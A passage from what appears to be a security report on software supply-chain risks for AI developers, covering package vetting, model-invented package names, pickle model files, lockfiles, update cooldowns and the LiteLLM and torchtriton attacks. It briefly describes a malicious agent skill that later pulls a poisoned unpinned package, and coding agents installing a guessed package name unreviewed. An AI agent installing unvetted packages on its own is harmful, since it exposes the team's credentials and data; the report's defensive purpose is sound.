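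Two successors appeared in 2026. One, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafts requirements for level 5. Machines with direct access to the weights would sit on an isolated network and run only the software they need, all of it tested and signed. The draft's supply-chain controls mostly concern hardware, suppliers and training data, so they offer little help with choosing Python packages.

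RAND's follow-up is more relevant to ordinary developers' machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five levels to the techniques that make models better, and supply-chain assurance again enters at level 3. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but these techniques are also in code and documents on researchers' laptops, where a package might read them even if it could never reach the weights. The paper allows a company to choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques.

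A team can assign each machine and pipeline in the inventory a sensitivity level based on what an intruder would find there. It can then vet each new package according to the most sensitive place the package will run.

### Questions to ask about a new package

Six questions cover most of what a reviewer can learn before admitting a package. For a throwaway experiment on a machine without credentials, the first two and the last may be enough.

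1. Is it needed? The standard library or a package already on the list may do the job. If the team wants one short function, writing it may cost less than watching a stranger's releases for years.
2. Is the name right? Copy it from the project's own documentation, and never from memory or a chatbot's answer. Check that the registry page links to the project's repository and that the repository gives the same package name. The second check matters because anyone can put a link to a famous repository on a malicious package's page.
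3. Who maintains it? Find out how many people can publish releases, whether any of them joined recently, and whether anyone still answers security reports. A single maintainer is common and no reason for refusal, but one phished account is then enough to compromise the package.
4. How do releases get made? Look for Trusted Publishing, and for a matching release in the repository for each version on the registry. The malicious agent-framework versions had none.
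5. What does it pull in? Pip's dry run lists every package that would come with it. Each name new to the company needs at least the first two questions. Small packages can matter a great deal here: Larson gives num2words, which spells out numbers, a "transitive blast radius" of more than 300,000 a day.
6. What can it reach? List the credentials, data and networks available wherever it will run. If the list is long, the team may do better to move the package than to study it further.

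A package can have good answers to the first five questions and still turn malicious next month. Only the answer to the sixth limits the damage if the reviewer is wrong, and it is also the only one the team can change without the maintainers' help.

The reviewer should record the decision, the permitted version, where it may run, an owner and a date for the next review. A package server should enforce the list, because engineers in a hurry will not consult a document.

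### What a Scorecard result can tell a reviewer

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, partly automates answering the third and fourth questions. It inspects a project's public repository, scores each check from 0 to 10, and averages the scores, giving more weight to checks for riskier failings.

Some checks cover how people maintain the project: whether it has been active recently, whether somebody reviews changes before they go in, whether the main branch is protected against direct edits, and whether there is a published way to report vulnerabilities. Others examine the release pipeline for jobs with more permissions than they need, dependencies without a fixed version, unsigned releases, and compiled files that nobody can read. Further checks cover known vulnerabilities and automated testing.

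One check, Dangerous-Workflow, looks for pipeline jobs that run outsiders' code with the project's own privileges. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko trace the original Trivy break-in to this kind of job. A failure on that check gives a reviewer a specific fault to investigate, which is more useful than an overall score of 6.1.

The evidence for the overall Scorecard score is weak. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan et al., 2023) used Scorecard results for npm and PyPI packages to predict the number of reported vulnerabilities in each. Code review, branch protection, active maintenance and a security policy were the most informative checks, but the models explained only 9 to 12% of the variation. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

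That doesn't mean good practices cause vulnerabilities. Popular, well-run projects attract more people looking for flaws and make flaws easier to report, so a count of reports partly measures attention. The count is also the wrong measure for judging the risk of malicious releases. The attackers who uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 used a stolen token and never touched the repository that Scorecard inspects. Learning whether scores predict compromise would require a study comparing the scores of compromised packages, recorded before each attack, with those of similar packages that weren't compromised. Until then, a minimum score for admission would be hard to justify and would mostly exclude small projects whose maintainers lack time for paperwork.

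### Package names invented by language models

Checking package names has become harder since developers started asking language models for code. A model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install the package, an attack known as slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues, in a study presented at USENIX Security 2025, measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 named packages that did not exist. They gave 16 models programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names, 81% of which each came from only one model.

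The models invented these packages without being asked trick questions. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural inventions like these from induced ones, where the person asks for a package that doesn't exist and the model answers as if it did. The natural kind is more dangerous because the developer has no reason to expect it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the package names against the live registries. The share of package mentions that named nonexistent packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, or from about one in 28 to one in 20. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the rest. But the lowest rate was no better than the lowest in 2024, 3.59%.

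The range applies only to large models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covered eight models in four programming languages. A 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model invented 35.6% of its Python package names, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version invented 12.6%. A team that runs a small coding model on its own hardware, perhaps for security, may get far more false names than users of a commercial service.

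In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name on the registry. For example, a program imports `yaml`, but the package is PyYAML. A developer who sees a correct import can therefore mistakenly ask pip to install a package of that name. Churilov corrected a related mistake in earlier drafts, which had counted many correct import statements as invented package names. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

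All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered only 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The other 24 may be harmless, since researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. Churilov found a more immediate danger in the models' suggestion of at least 23 names that had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

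When a model suggests a package, the useful check is whether its name is on the company's own list of admitted packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking, while the model is still writing, that the name exists. This catches names that don't exist, but installing those would have failed anyway. If an attacker has registered the name, it passes the check.

This matters most for coding agents, which can run the installer themselves. Churilov excluded agents from the study and noted that looking packages up might stop them from inventing names. An agent that searches the registry before installing should make fewer errors than a model answering from memory. But when a chatbot invents a name, a person has to type or paste the command and has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent that meets a missing-module error may install the likeliest name and carry on, leaving only a line in a long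 log. The published rates measure how often models write a wrong name, so they can't show how often agents install a malicious package. A team doesn't need to know that rate if it makes agents request new packages through the same procedure as everyone else.

### Model files that can run code

A downloaded model can need the same scrutiny as a package. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes shared models from 2023 and early 2024 that contained programs for stealing data or opening backdoors. The danger depends largely on the file format.

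Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of the instructions supply numbers and text, but one fetches a function by name from any module Python can import, and another calls that function with values from the file. Ordinary models need these two instructions because PyTorch calls a function to reassemble each block of weights. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs system commands. Python calls the function while loading the file, so loading an untrusted file to inspect it runs any commands inside.

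Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default loads a file only if all the functions it uses are on a short approved list. Earlier versions had this restriction as an option, but a flaw let a crafted file bypass it, so old installations lack this protection.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, stores model weights without any instructions that could call a function. The file starts with the length of a header, followed by the header, which lists each block of weights with its number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loader copies into memory.

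A model in the safetensors format can still come with code. Some repositories include Python files that define an unusual model design, and the transformers library will run them if the user sets the option `trust_remote_code`. A reviewer should treat the use of that option as a request to admit a new package. A reviewer also can't tell from the format whether somebody trained the model to misbehave.

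Scanners that search pickle files for suspicious functions are unreliable. *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that the scanners it tested missed known malicious models. The paper's tool works out which functions a given machine-learning library needs and blocks the rest. It rejected every malicious model in the test collection but also failed to load about a fifth of the harmless ones. For a company, blocking a harmless model is usually better than loading a malicious one, because someone can investigate why it was blocked.

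The simplest admission rule is to accept safetensors and refuse pickle. If a team needs a model that exists only as a pickle, it can load the file once on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access, save the weights as safetensors, and discard the machine.

### A worked decision on LiteLLM

Suppose that two teams at one company ask for LiteLLM in December 2026. The first runs the small vLLM service from the beginning of this report and wants LiteLLM to send it test questions. That request fails at the first question: vLLM accepts the same kind of requests as OpenAI's own service, so the openai library already on the team's list will do. The second team wants to compare answers from six commercial providers. LiteLLM supports more than 100, and six separate clients would mean six more packages to review. The reviewer might write:

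> The evaluation team may run LiteLLM on one dedicated server. Nobody may install it on laptops, training machines or release pipelines. The package name matches the project's repository. A company maintains the package and now uses Trusted Publishing, but it has had two security incidents this year, so this decision assumes that a future release could be malicious. The server may hold keys for six providers, each with a spending limit, but no cloud or cluster credentials. It may connect only to those providers. The team will install the version and hashes in the attached lockfile and will ask again before upgrading. The evaluation lead owns this decision, which expires on 1 June 2027.

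The March malware is a rough test of these conditions. According to Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, it collected credentials and, if it found a token for a Kubernetes cluster, tried to install itself on every machine in that cluster. On this server it would have found six keys and no way into the cluster, and the connection rule would have stopped it from sending the keys to its lookalike address. If that rule had failed, the team would have had to replace the keys and might have lost money up to the spending limits.

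Only the test questions and answers remain exposed, since they pass through LiteLLM by design. A malicious version could copy them and might find a way to send them out through a permitted provider. If the questions contained customer records or unpublished research, the reviewer should refuse the request or require harmless test data first.

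## Pinning versions and delaying updates

The evaluation team has permission to run only one version of LiteLLM, which its lockfile fixes. The team will eventually want a newer version and will have to decide how long to wait after a release before trusting it. Pinning means fixing exactly which code a machine installs, so that new code arrives only when somebody approves it. A cooldown is a rule that blocks new versions for a set time after they are published, so that others have a chance to examine them first.

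### What a lockfile adds to a list of versions

The command `pip freeze` prints the name and version of every installed package. PyPI warns that this list is not a lockfile because it contains no hashes, but many teams save it and treat it as one.

The hashes matter because one version can consist of many files. A project may publish a dozen wheels for different systems, plus a source distribution. PyPI does not let a publisher replace a file, but a publisher can add one to an existing version, and pip will choose it if it suits the machine better. Somebody with a stolen token could therefore add a malicious wheel to a version that thousands of teams had already pinned. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026), but pinning only version numbers still leaves a team exposed for the first 14 days, and on any other package server that lacks such a rule.

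If the team also records hashes, the installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and stops when one doesn't match. With `--require-hashes`, pip requires a hash for every package, including transitive dependencies. The commands `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` write files that include hashes, and pip 26.1, released in April 2026, has an experimental `pip lock` command. Willison (2026) ran it on just two packages and got a 519-line file.

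Automated jobs should install from the lockfile without updating it. The command is `uv sync --locked` in uv and `npm ci` in npm. Both stop with an error if the lockfile no longer matches the project's stated requirements.

Pinning only the packages an engineer asked for is a poor substitute for a complete lockfile, which also fixes the versions of transitive dependencies. In *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), He, Vasilescu and Kästner simulated version constraints across npm and found that pinning direct dependencies alone can even increase a project's exposure to malicious updates. Pinning worked better in their simulations when the maintainers of critical packages coordinated it. A single company can't arrange that, but it can use complete lockfiles for its own applications.

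Small scripts often run without these protections. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes SafeDep's demonstration of an attack through skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. A skill's author writes a harmless script that names a package without a version. Months later, the author publishes a malicious version of that package, and uv installs it the next time the agent runs the script. Reviewing the skill beforehand would find nothing, because the malicious version doesn't exist yet. A lockfile for the script would prevent the attack.

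Lockfiles don't detect malicious code. A team that created one at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026 could have recorded the hash of a malicious LiteLLM release, and every later install would have checked only that the package matched that hash.

### Pipeline add-ons and container images

Release pipelines usually request their add-ons by tag, and a tag can be moved to different code. This let the Trivy attackers deliver malicious code to projects that had requested an old version. A commit hash is safer because Git computes it from the content of one saved state of the code, so nobody can make it point to something else. PyPI recommends commit hashes over tags for this reason. Developers can note the corresponding release in a comment beside the hash.

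A pinned add-on may still download other things when it runs. A pipeline can pin the add-on that runs a scanner but still get whatever version of the scanner came out that morning. Somebody has to check the add-on's code for downloads and pin those versions too.

Container images have the same weakness. On 21 October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's own release pipeline to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four image tags that pointed to infected images: `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. A cautious engineer might have chosen `main-stable` for its name. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), the release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, but the images stayed up until 14:20. Anyone who requested an earlier image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents, would still have received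 that earlier image.

Cooldowns are little help against moved tags. In the Trivy attack, the version requested was old enough to pass any waiting period, and only the code behind it was new. *Dependency cooldowns*, on Christian Schneider's website, therefore treats the attack as a different kind of case from LiteLLM.

### How many LiteLLM installs took the newest version

PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest release comes from comparing download rates. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 a minute. During the March attack, people and automated jobs downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute, which is 39 to 53% of the normal rate.

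This assumes that installs ran at their weekly average rate during the attack. Much of the traffic comes from jobs that run when engineers change code, so the normal rate may have been higher than average at that hour on Tuesday 24 March. If it was, the share of unpinned installs was lower than estimated.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites a count by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads in the October attack. Over 104 minutes, that is about 470 a minute, or 24 to 32% of the normal rate in March. The rate may be lower because more users began pinning versions or delaying updates after the first attack. But LiteLLM's total traffic may also have changed by October, and Wiz may have counted downloads differently from PyPI, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even at the lower rate, many machines were installing code less than two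 hours old.

### Setting a cooldown

Most installers can now enforce a cooldown themselves. PyPI's incident report gives the settings for pip and uv. Willison lists the first supporting version of each tool, drawing largely on a survey by Andrew Nesbitt, *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Each setting below makes the installer wait three days.

| Installer | Setting | First version |
|---|---|---|
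| pip | `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`, under `[install]` in `pip.conf` | 26.1 |
| uv | `exclude-newer = "P3D"` in `uv.toml` | 0.9.17 |
| npm | `min-release-age=3` in `.npmrc` | 11.10.0 |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge: 4320` in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` | 10.16 |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate: 4320` in `.yarnrc.yml` | 4.10.0 |
| Bun | `minimumReleaseAge = 259200`, under `[install]` in `bunfig.toml` | 1.3 |
| Deno | `--minimum-dependency-age=P3D`, when running `deno update` | 2.6 |

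npm measures the cooldown in days, pnpm and Yarn in minutes, and Bun in seconds. An engineer who copied a value of 3 from npm's settings into Bun's would get a cooldown of three seconds and no warning.

The setting is therefore worth testing on a package with a recent release. Three days after publishing version 0.31 of a tool called LLM, Willison asked pip for a version at least four days old and got 0.30. The same test is useful for any package server other than PyPI, because an installer can apply a cooldown only if the server reports when each file was uploaded.

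Update bots need their own cooldown setting. Dependabot, GitHub's bot, watches registries and proposes a change to the project when a dependency has a new version. Since July 2026, it has waited three days by default before proposing an ordinary update. That delay covers only the bot's proposals, so an engineer or coding agent running `pip install` gets the newest version unless the installer has a cooldown too.

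Before the default changed, few projects had turned the feature on. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot, about 9%, had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays they had set, 64% were seven days. Another repository had misspelled the setting as `default` instead of `default-days`, so its cooldown had no effect.

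None of the 135 gave up the feature during the ten-month study. A few removed it temporarily, mostly because it didn't yet work with some type of package and had stopped Dependabot from running. So maintainers seem to find a week's delay tolerable. The study did not measure whether the delay kept any malware out.

### How long to wait

One way to choose a cooldown length is to subtract candidate lengths from the exposure windows of known attacks. The table shows how long each malicious release would still have been installable after the cooldown ended.

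| Attack | Exposure window | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | About 45 min | None | None | None | None |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | None | None | None | None |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | None | None | None | None |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | None | None | None | None |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to 5 days | 4 days | 2 days | None | None |
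| xz, 2024 | About 5 weeks | Nearly 5 weeks | Over 4 weeks | About 4 weeks | Under a week |

A four-hour cooldown would have been barely enough to avoid the first four attacks. These attacks are evidence for having a cooldown, but we can't tell from them whether a week is better than a day.

The argument for waiting a week is that some malicious releases take more than a day to discover. Torchtriton appeared on PyPI at Christmas, when many people who might have noticed it were presumably on holiday. A one-day cooldown on a release published on a Friday night would also end during the weekend. According to Nesbitt, the security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks in November 2025 and found that eight had windows of less than a week. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) also recommends a week, on the grounds that developers rarely need a release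 newer than that. Older research by the security company JFrog, reported in Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats*, favoured about 14 days.

All these analyses leave out undiscovered malware, which biases their results in favour of cooldowns. They also count attacks instead of infections avoided. A better study, which nobody seems to have published, would replay the update histories of real projects under different cooldowns and count both the malicious releases the projects avoided and the days they spent with known vulnerabilities.

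In the table, a thirty-day cooldown adds little protection over a seven-day one. Its only added benefit is a shorter exposure to xz, which most people would have received from their Linux distribution, where a cooldown in pip has no effect. It also delays every bug fix by another three weeks.

Delaying bug fixes is a bigger drawback of cooldowns than it first appears. A cooldown works against malware because the registry removes the malicious version before the waiting period ends, but a version with an ordinary bug stays on the registry. LiteLLM reports that versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke a cost-saving feature for some users of Anthropic's models from 4 July 2026, which doubled or tripled affected teams' daily spending. Version 1.91.2 fixed the bug on 10 July. A seven-day cooldown would have kept the bug out at first, then admitted 1.91.0 at about the time the fix appeared, and blocked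 the fix until 17 July. A team therefore needs a way to skip a version it knows is faulty, and a lockfile lets it do so by keeping the old version in place.

A seven-day delay is a reasonable default for a company's own machines. A three-day delay would have stopped nearly all the same attacks, and it is better than a longer one that engineers switch off.

### Whether cooldowns depend on other people's bad luck

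Security companies scan new uploads without waiting for anyone to install them, and they have commercial reasons to be the first to find malware. This partly answers critics who ask who would catch it if everybody waited a week to update.

That answer is incomplete, though, because users already running the affected versions helped to expose both the March LiteLLM malware and the xz backdoor. With fewer early users, there would be fewer such chance discoveries, and attacks that scanners miss could last longer. Datadog Security Labs, whose own tool GuardDog looks for malicious packages, points out that such tools work only when they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. Compiled code is also harder to scan, and the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 was compiled.

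If at least a quarter of installs still take the newest version, it will be a long time before everyone delays updates. A company with the resources to help could install new releases early on an isolated machine with fake credentials and report anything suspicious. For a small team, waiting is sensible even if it relies on others to try new releases first.

Attackers can also adapt by writing malware that stays dormant until the cooldown has passed. Vishal Agarwal, quoted by ReversingLabs, expects patient attackers to do this. Dormancy doesn't hide the code from a scanner that reads files without running them, and it gives the real maintainers more time to notice a release they didn't make. A worm that needs fresh tokens from each victim also spreads much more slowly if it has to wait eight days at every step.

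Pinning versions and delaying updates would not stop an attacker as patient as the one behind xz, who spent years gaining the maintainer's trust. Delaying updates protects against quick attacks on many victims, which account for most attacks on AI packages so far.

### Security fixes that arrive late

The most serious objection to cooldowns is that they delay fixes as well as malware. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply chain security for coding agents, calls a dependency "stale" when a project's declaration doesn't fetch the dependency's latest release, and treats staleness as a security risk in itself. Every cooldown deliberately makes dependencies stale by that definition.

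In April 2026, a flaw was disclosed in the LiteLLM code that checks users' keys. It let an outsider insert database commands into a request, and LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. Attackers were exploiting it about 36 hours after disclosure, so a three-day cooldown that began at disclosure would have ended about a day and a half too late.

The cooldown would have begun earlier, because the developers released the repaired version, 1.83.7, before they published the advisory, the formal notice of the flaw. LiteLLM's notice about another flaw shows that 1.83.7 was out by about 21 April, and its post on the database flaw is dated 29 April. A team with a three-day cooldown may well have been free to install the repair by the time attackers learned of the problem, but it would have had to notice the release without any warning that it was urgent.

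That head start could disappear if attackers stop waiting for advisories. When a project releases a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old and ask an AI model which vulnerability the change repairs. LiteLLM's *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (2026) states that the company now assumes attack traffic "follows releases". It gives no example of an attack that began this way, but the method requires only two public versions and a capable model. The assumption is prudent for a service exposed to the public internet.

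AI also increases the number of fixes. LiteLLM's update in July 2026 listed 38 security fixes. In November the company announced that the security firm Trail of Bits, in a programme run with OpenAI, had finished looking for flaws in its code, and that the company would release the fixes over three to four weeks. If a team that uses such a project exempts every security fix from the cooldown, it will often install releases on their first day, when malware is most dangerous.

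Working out which fixes are urgent is hard. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes complaints from participants in a government summit that the tools which flag outdated components produce too many alerts. Teams can narrow the list by asking whether an attacker could reach the flaw on a particular machine. The database flaw in LiteLLM was an emergency for a company whose server accepted requests from the internet, but much less urgent for one whose server accepted requests only from four colleagues.

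### Letting an urgent fix through

Dependabot and Renovate, another widely used update bot, both skip the cooldown for security updates by default. In a forum discussion of Woodruff's article *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, one commenter suggested that attackers would exploit this by labeling their malware a security fix.

Dependabot bases its security updates on GitHub's advisory database, not on labels in release notes. GitHub's staff review the database's entries, which name the affected and repaired versions. A person who grants exceptions should be as strict and look for an advisory from someone other than whoever uploaded the release, such as GitHub, a national security agency or the researcher who found the flaw. A message from the project's own account is weaker evidence, because an attacker who can publish a release may also control that account.

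Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that a cooldown can't distinguish an urgent fix by a trusted maintainer from a compromised release. Sonatype sells tools that it says can do this, but it is right about cooldowns. Automatic checks of how a release was published can't reliably make the distinction either. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) tested a rule in pnpm that flags a release if its publication records are weaker than those of earlier releases. The rule could have applied to only 17.5% of the attacked packages in the study, because the others had no such records to begin with. pnpm flagged 17 malicious releases, but attackers could have got 15 of them past the rule by adding the missing records. LiteLLM 1.107.0 came from the project's real pipeline with a real signature. A team should not install an urgent release that fails such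 a check, but passing the check is not a good enough reason to install it early.

The exception should be narrow. PyPI shows how to bypass pip's cooldown by setting it to zero days and naming one exact version. Naming the version is right, but the zero-day setting applies to everything pip resolves in that command, so a brand-new release of a transitive dependency could be installed with the fix. Adding `--no-deps` makes pip install only the named package, and the team can then check that its existing dependencies still satisfy the new version. In uv, the `exclude-newer-package` setting changes the rule for a single package, and pnpm and Yarn have lists of exempt packages. Exemptions on these lists should have an end date, because one left in place after the emergency lets in every future release of that package on its first day, including a malicious one.

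A small fix is also easier to check than a large release. Since April 2026, LiteLLM has used the last part of its version number for urgent fixes and the middle part for weekly releases. An update from 1.106.4 to 1.106.5 should therefore have far fewer changes to read than an update to the next weekly release.

### LiteLLM's private registry

LiteLLM has also tried to stay ahead of attackers by giving a fix to some users before making it public. On 6 October 2026 the company finished fixing a flaw that let an outsider become an administrator of a LiteLLM server and, in some configurations, run any code on it. The flaw affected only servers with an enterprise licence. LiteLLM set up a private package registry, notified its enterprise customers and gave them credentials to download the fixed versions. It published the fix and the advisory on 27 October.

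LiteLLM considers the trial a success, though an expensive one, because its engineers had to build, test and publish every release twice for three weeks. Making sure that every customer knew about the fix and had installed it was even harder, so the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned.

The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared in the middle of those three weeks. Customers on the private release were not affected. PyTorchKR told people who had installed the malware from PyPI to go back to 1.106.2, which was clean but lacked the fix in 1.106.5. Any enterprise customer who had missed LiteLLM's message and followed that advice would still have had the flaw after removing the malware.

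The arrangement was reasonable in October because only the people who got the fix were at risk, but that will not always be true. The private registry became permanent on 12 November, according to LiteLLM's list of posts, and the Trail of Bits repairs for the most severe flaws are to go there first. If those flaws also affect the free version, its users will be running vulnerable servers while paying customers already have the fixes.

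LiteLLM defends the delay by arguing that a public fix helps attackers immediately but most users only later. Publishing to everyone on the first day would indeed expose users who are slow to upgrade. But the delay does not help users of the free version. They still have to upgrade before attackers exploit the flaw when the fix is published weeks later, and someone else may find the flaw before then. LiteLLM is written largely in Python, so anyone who obtains a fixed copy can read the change. The more customers receive the fix early, the more likely it is to leak to an attacker while free users have no fix.

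Linux distributions have long shared secret fixes through a private mailing list. It admits distributions that can pass a fix on to many users, including those that charge nothing, and limits secrecy to 14 days. LiteLLM could similarly admit large users who don't pay, or projects that include LiteLLM in their own software, and set a firm limit on secrecy. The company says it is considering how to include open-source users, but it had not announced a method when it introduced the registry.

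Early access helps a customer only if somebody reads the notices. A company that pays for LiteLLM should check before an emergency that its security contact is current and that its servers can install from the private registry.

### A rule for ordinary updates and urgent fixes

For ordinary updates, teams should install only from a lockfile with hashes and rebuild it every week or two with a seven-day cooldown. They should pin pipeline add-ons by commit and images by digest, and update them on the same schedule. They should also set the cooldown in every installer, to cover commands that people and agents run by hand.

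For a security fix, the team should work through these steps in order:

1. Find an advisory from a source outside the project's own release channel that names the flaw and the repaired version. Without one, treat the release as ordinary.
2. Check whether an attacker could reach the flaw on the team's own machines. If not, wait the full seven days.
3. If so, try to close the route at once by restricting who can connect or by turning off the affected feature. If that works, the fix can wait out the cooldown.
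4. If the route has to stay open, install the exact repaired version the same day and keep the cooldown for everything else. Read the changes first, and try the release on a machine without real credentials.

An enterprise customer who heard about LiteLLM's flaw on 27 October would have reached the third step within minutes. The repaired version, 1.106.5, was a few hours old, and the same project had published malware six days earlier. The customer could have blocked outside connections to the server and tested the new version on an isolated machine before deciding whether to deploy it. A customer whose business depended on outside connections would have had to install it that day, because a known way to take over the server was more dangerous than the possibility of a second malicious release in a week.

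## Building and running an internal package mirror

An internal mirror is a package server that a company runs itself. The company's machines install packages from it instead of from public registries. This lets the company apply a cooldown in one place, rather than separately in pip, uv and npm on several hundred machines, where somebody can change a setting or forget a machine. How much protection the mirror gives depends on which packages it holds and how they get in.

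### Four designs

| Design | Protection against malicious releases | Labour | Storage | Delay before a new version is available | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the registry | None by itself | Low | Tens of terabytes for PyPI | Minutes to hours | Bandersnatch, Pulp |
| Proxy that fetches on request | Good with a cooldown, almost none without | Low | Only what staff have used | Length of the cooldown | devpi, Sonatype Nexus, JFrog Artifactory, AWS CodeArtifact |
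| Curated server | High, if the reviews are good | High | Small | Days or weeks | devpi, Pulp, or a plain folder of wheels |
| Packages rebuilt from source | Stops files that don't match the project's code | Very high, or a subscription | Small to moderate | Until the build works | Fromager, Chainguard Libraries |

Bandersnatch, an open-source tool from the same volunteer group as pip, copies all of PyPI and then keeps fetching new files. At the 2025 rate, it would fetch about 10,700 files a day, including malware. A full mirror suits a network that has to work without the internet and where nobody can predict which packages users will need. At Amazon's long-standing list price for standard cloud storage, $23 per terabyte a month, storing 30 terabytes would cost about $700 a month, far less than an engineer's time.

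A proxy downloads a package when someone first requests it and keeps the file for later requests. Without further rules, the first person to request a malicious release gets it. A cooldown on the proxy, which holds back new releases for a set period, would have stopped the short-lived malicious releases of 2026.

A curated server holds only package versions that somebody has approved, and every transitive dependency needs approval too. If a small service has 150 packages in its lockfile and a tenth of them need updating each month, reviewers must make 15 decisions a month for that service alone.

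Rebuilding means making a package's wheels again from the source code in its repository. This would have kept out the March LiteLLM releases, whose malware was never in the code on GitHub. It doesn't help when the malicious code is in the repository. The builder has to run every project's build scripts, so the build machines need isolation. Rebuilt wheels usually have different hashes from the public ones, so teams have to generate their lockfiles from the server that hosts the rebuilt wheels. Fromager is an open-source tool that rebuilds a whole tree of Python dependencies, and Chainguard sells access to packages it has rebuilt.

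For most AI developers, a sensible arrangement is a proxy with a cooldown for ordinary machines and a curated index for release pipelines and machines that can reach model weights. One server can usually provide both. A small company would find it hard to justify rebuilding every package itself, but it may be worth buying rebuilt packages from a supplier for those sensitive machines.

### The torchtriton attack

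The December 2022 attack on PyTorch's users shows why it matters which server an installer gets each package from. To install PyTorch's nightly build, users ran a pip command that added PyTorch's own index to the search with `--extra-index-url`. The build needed torchtriton, a package containing a compiler for GPU code. PyTorch hosted torchtriton only on its own index because the file was too large for PyPI, according to adamcysec's *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*. Nobody had registered the name on PyPI.

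An attacker copied PyTorch's torchtriton package, added a malicious program, gave the result a higher version number and uploaded it to PyPI. From 25 December, pip found two packages called torchtriton and installed the attacker's.

PyTorch's explanation that PyPI "takes precedence" is misleading. According to pip's documentation, pip checks every index it has and takes the best version, without giving any index priority. As adamcysec points out, pip installed the attacker's package because it had a higher version number. PyTorch could therefore have beaten that upload by publishing a higher number, but the attacker could then have published an even higher one.

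The malicious program recorded the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder and the environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens. It also read the system's list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, the folder that holds login keys for other servers, and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, which excluded most model weights but few keys or scripts. It sent this data out through DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses, so a firewall that blocked only web traffic would not have stopped it.

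The attack affected people who installed PyTorch's Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December. Users of the stable releases were safe. BleepingComputer counted more than 2,300 downloads, according to SC Media. The number of victims is probably lower, because the program ran only when code imported the triton package, and PyTorch didn't import it by default.

PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December. According to a participant in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, the change that removed the dependency came about six hours later, at 22:49. The developers took down the nightly packages that needed torchtriton and renamed the dependency pytorch-triton. They registered the new name on PyPI with an empty placeholder package, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version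 and give them the old name. They also told users to uninstall the packages and empty pip's cache, since pip might otherwise have reinstalled the malicious file from the cache.

The uploader claimed to be a researcher. The package's PyPI page described it as a test for dependency confusion, and Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* quotes the uploader as saying they had notified Facebook, PyTorch's original developer, on 29 December. The uploader's account may be true, but a test only needs to show that the package ran, and this one copied private keys. Anyone who had run it needed to replace their keys, whatever the uploader had intended.

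### How pip and uv choose between indexes today

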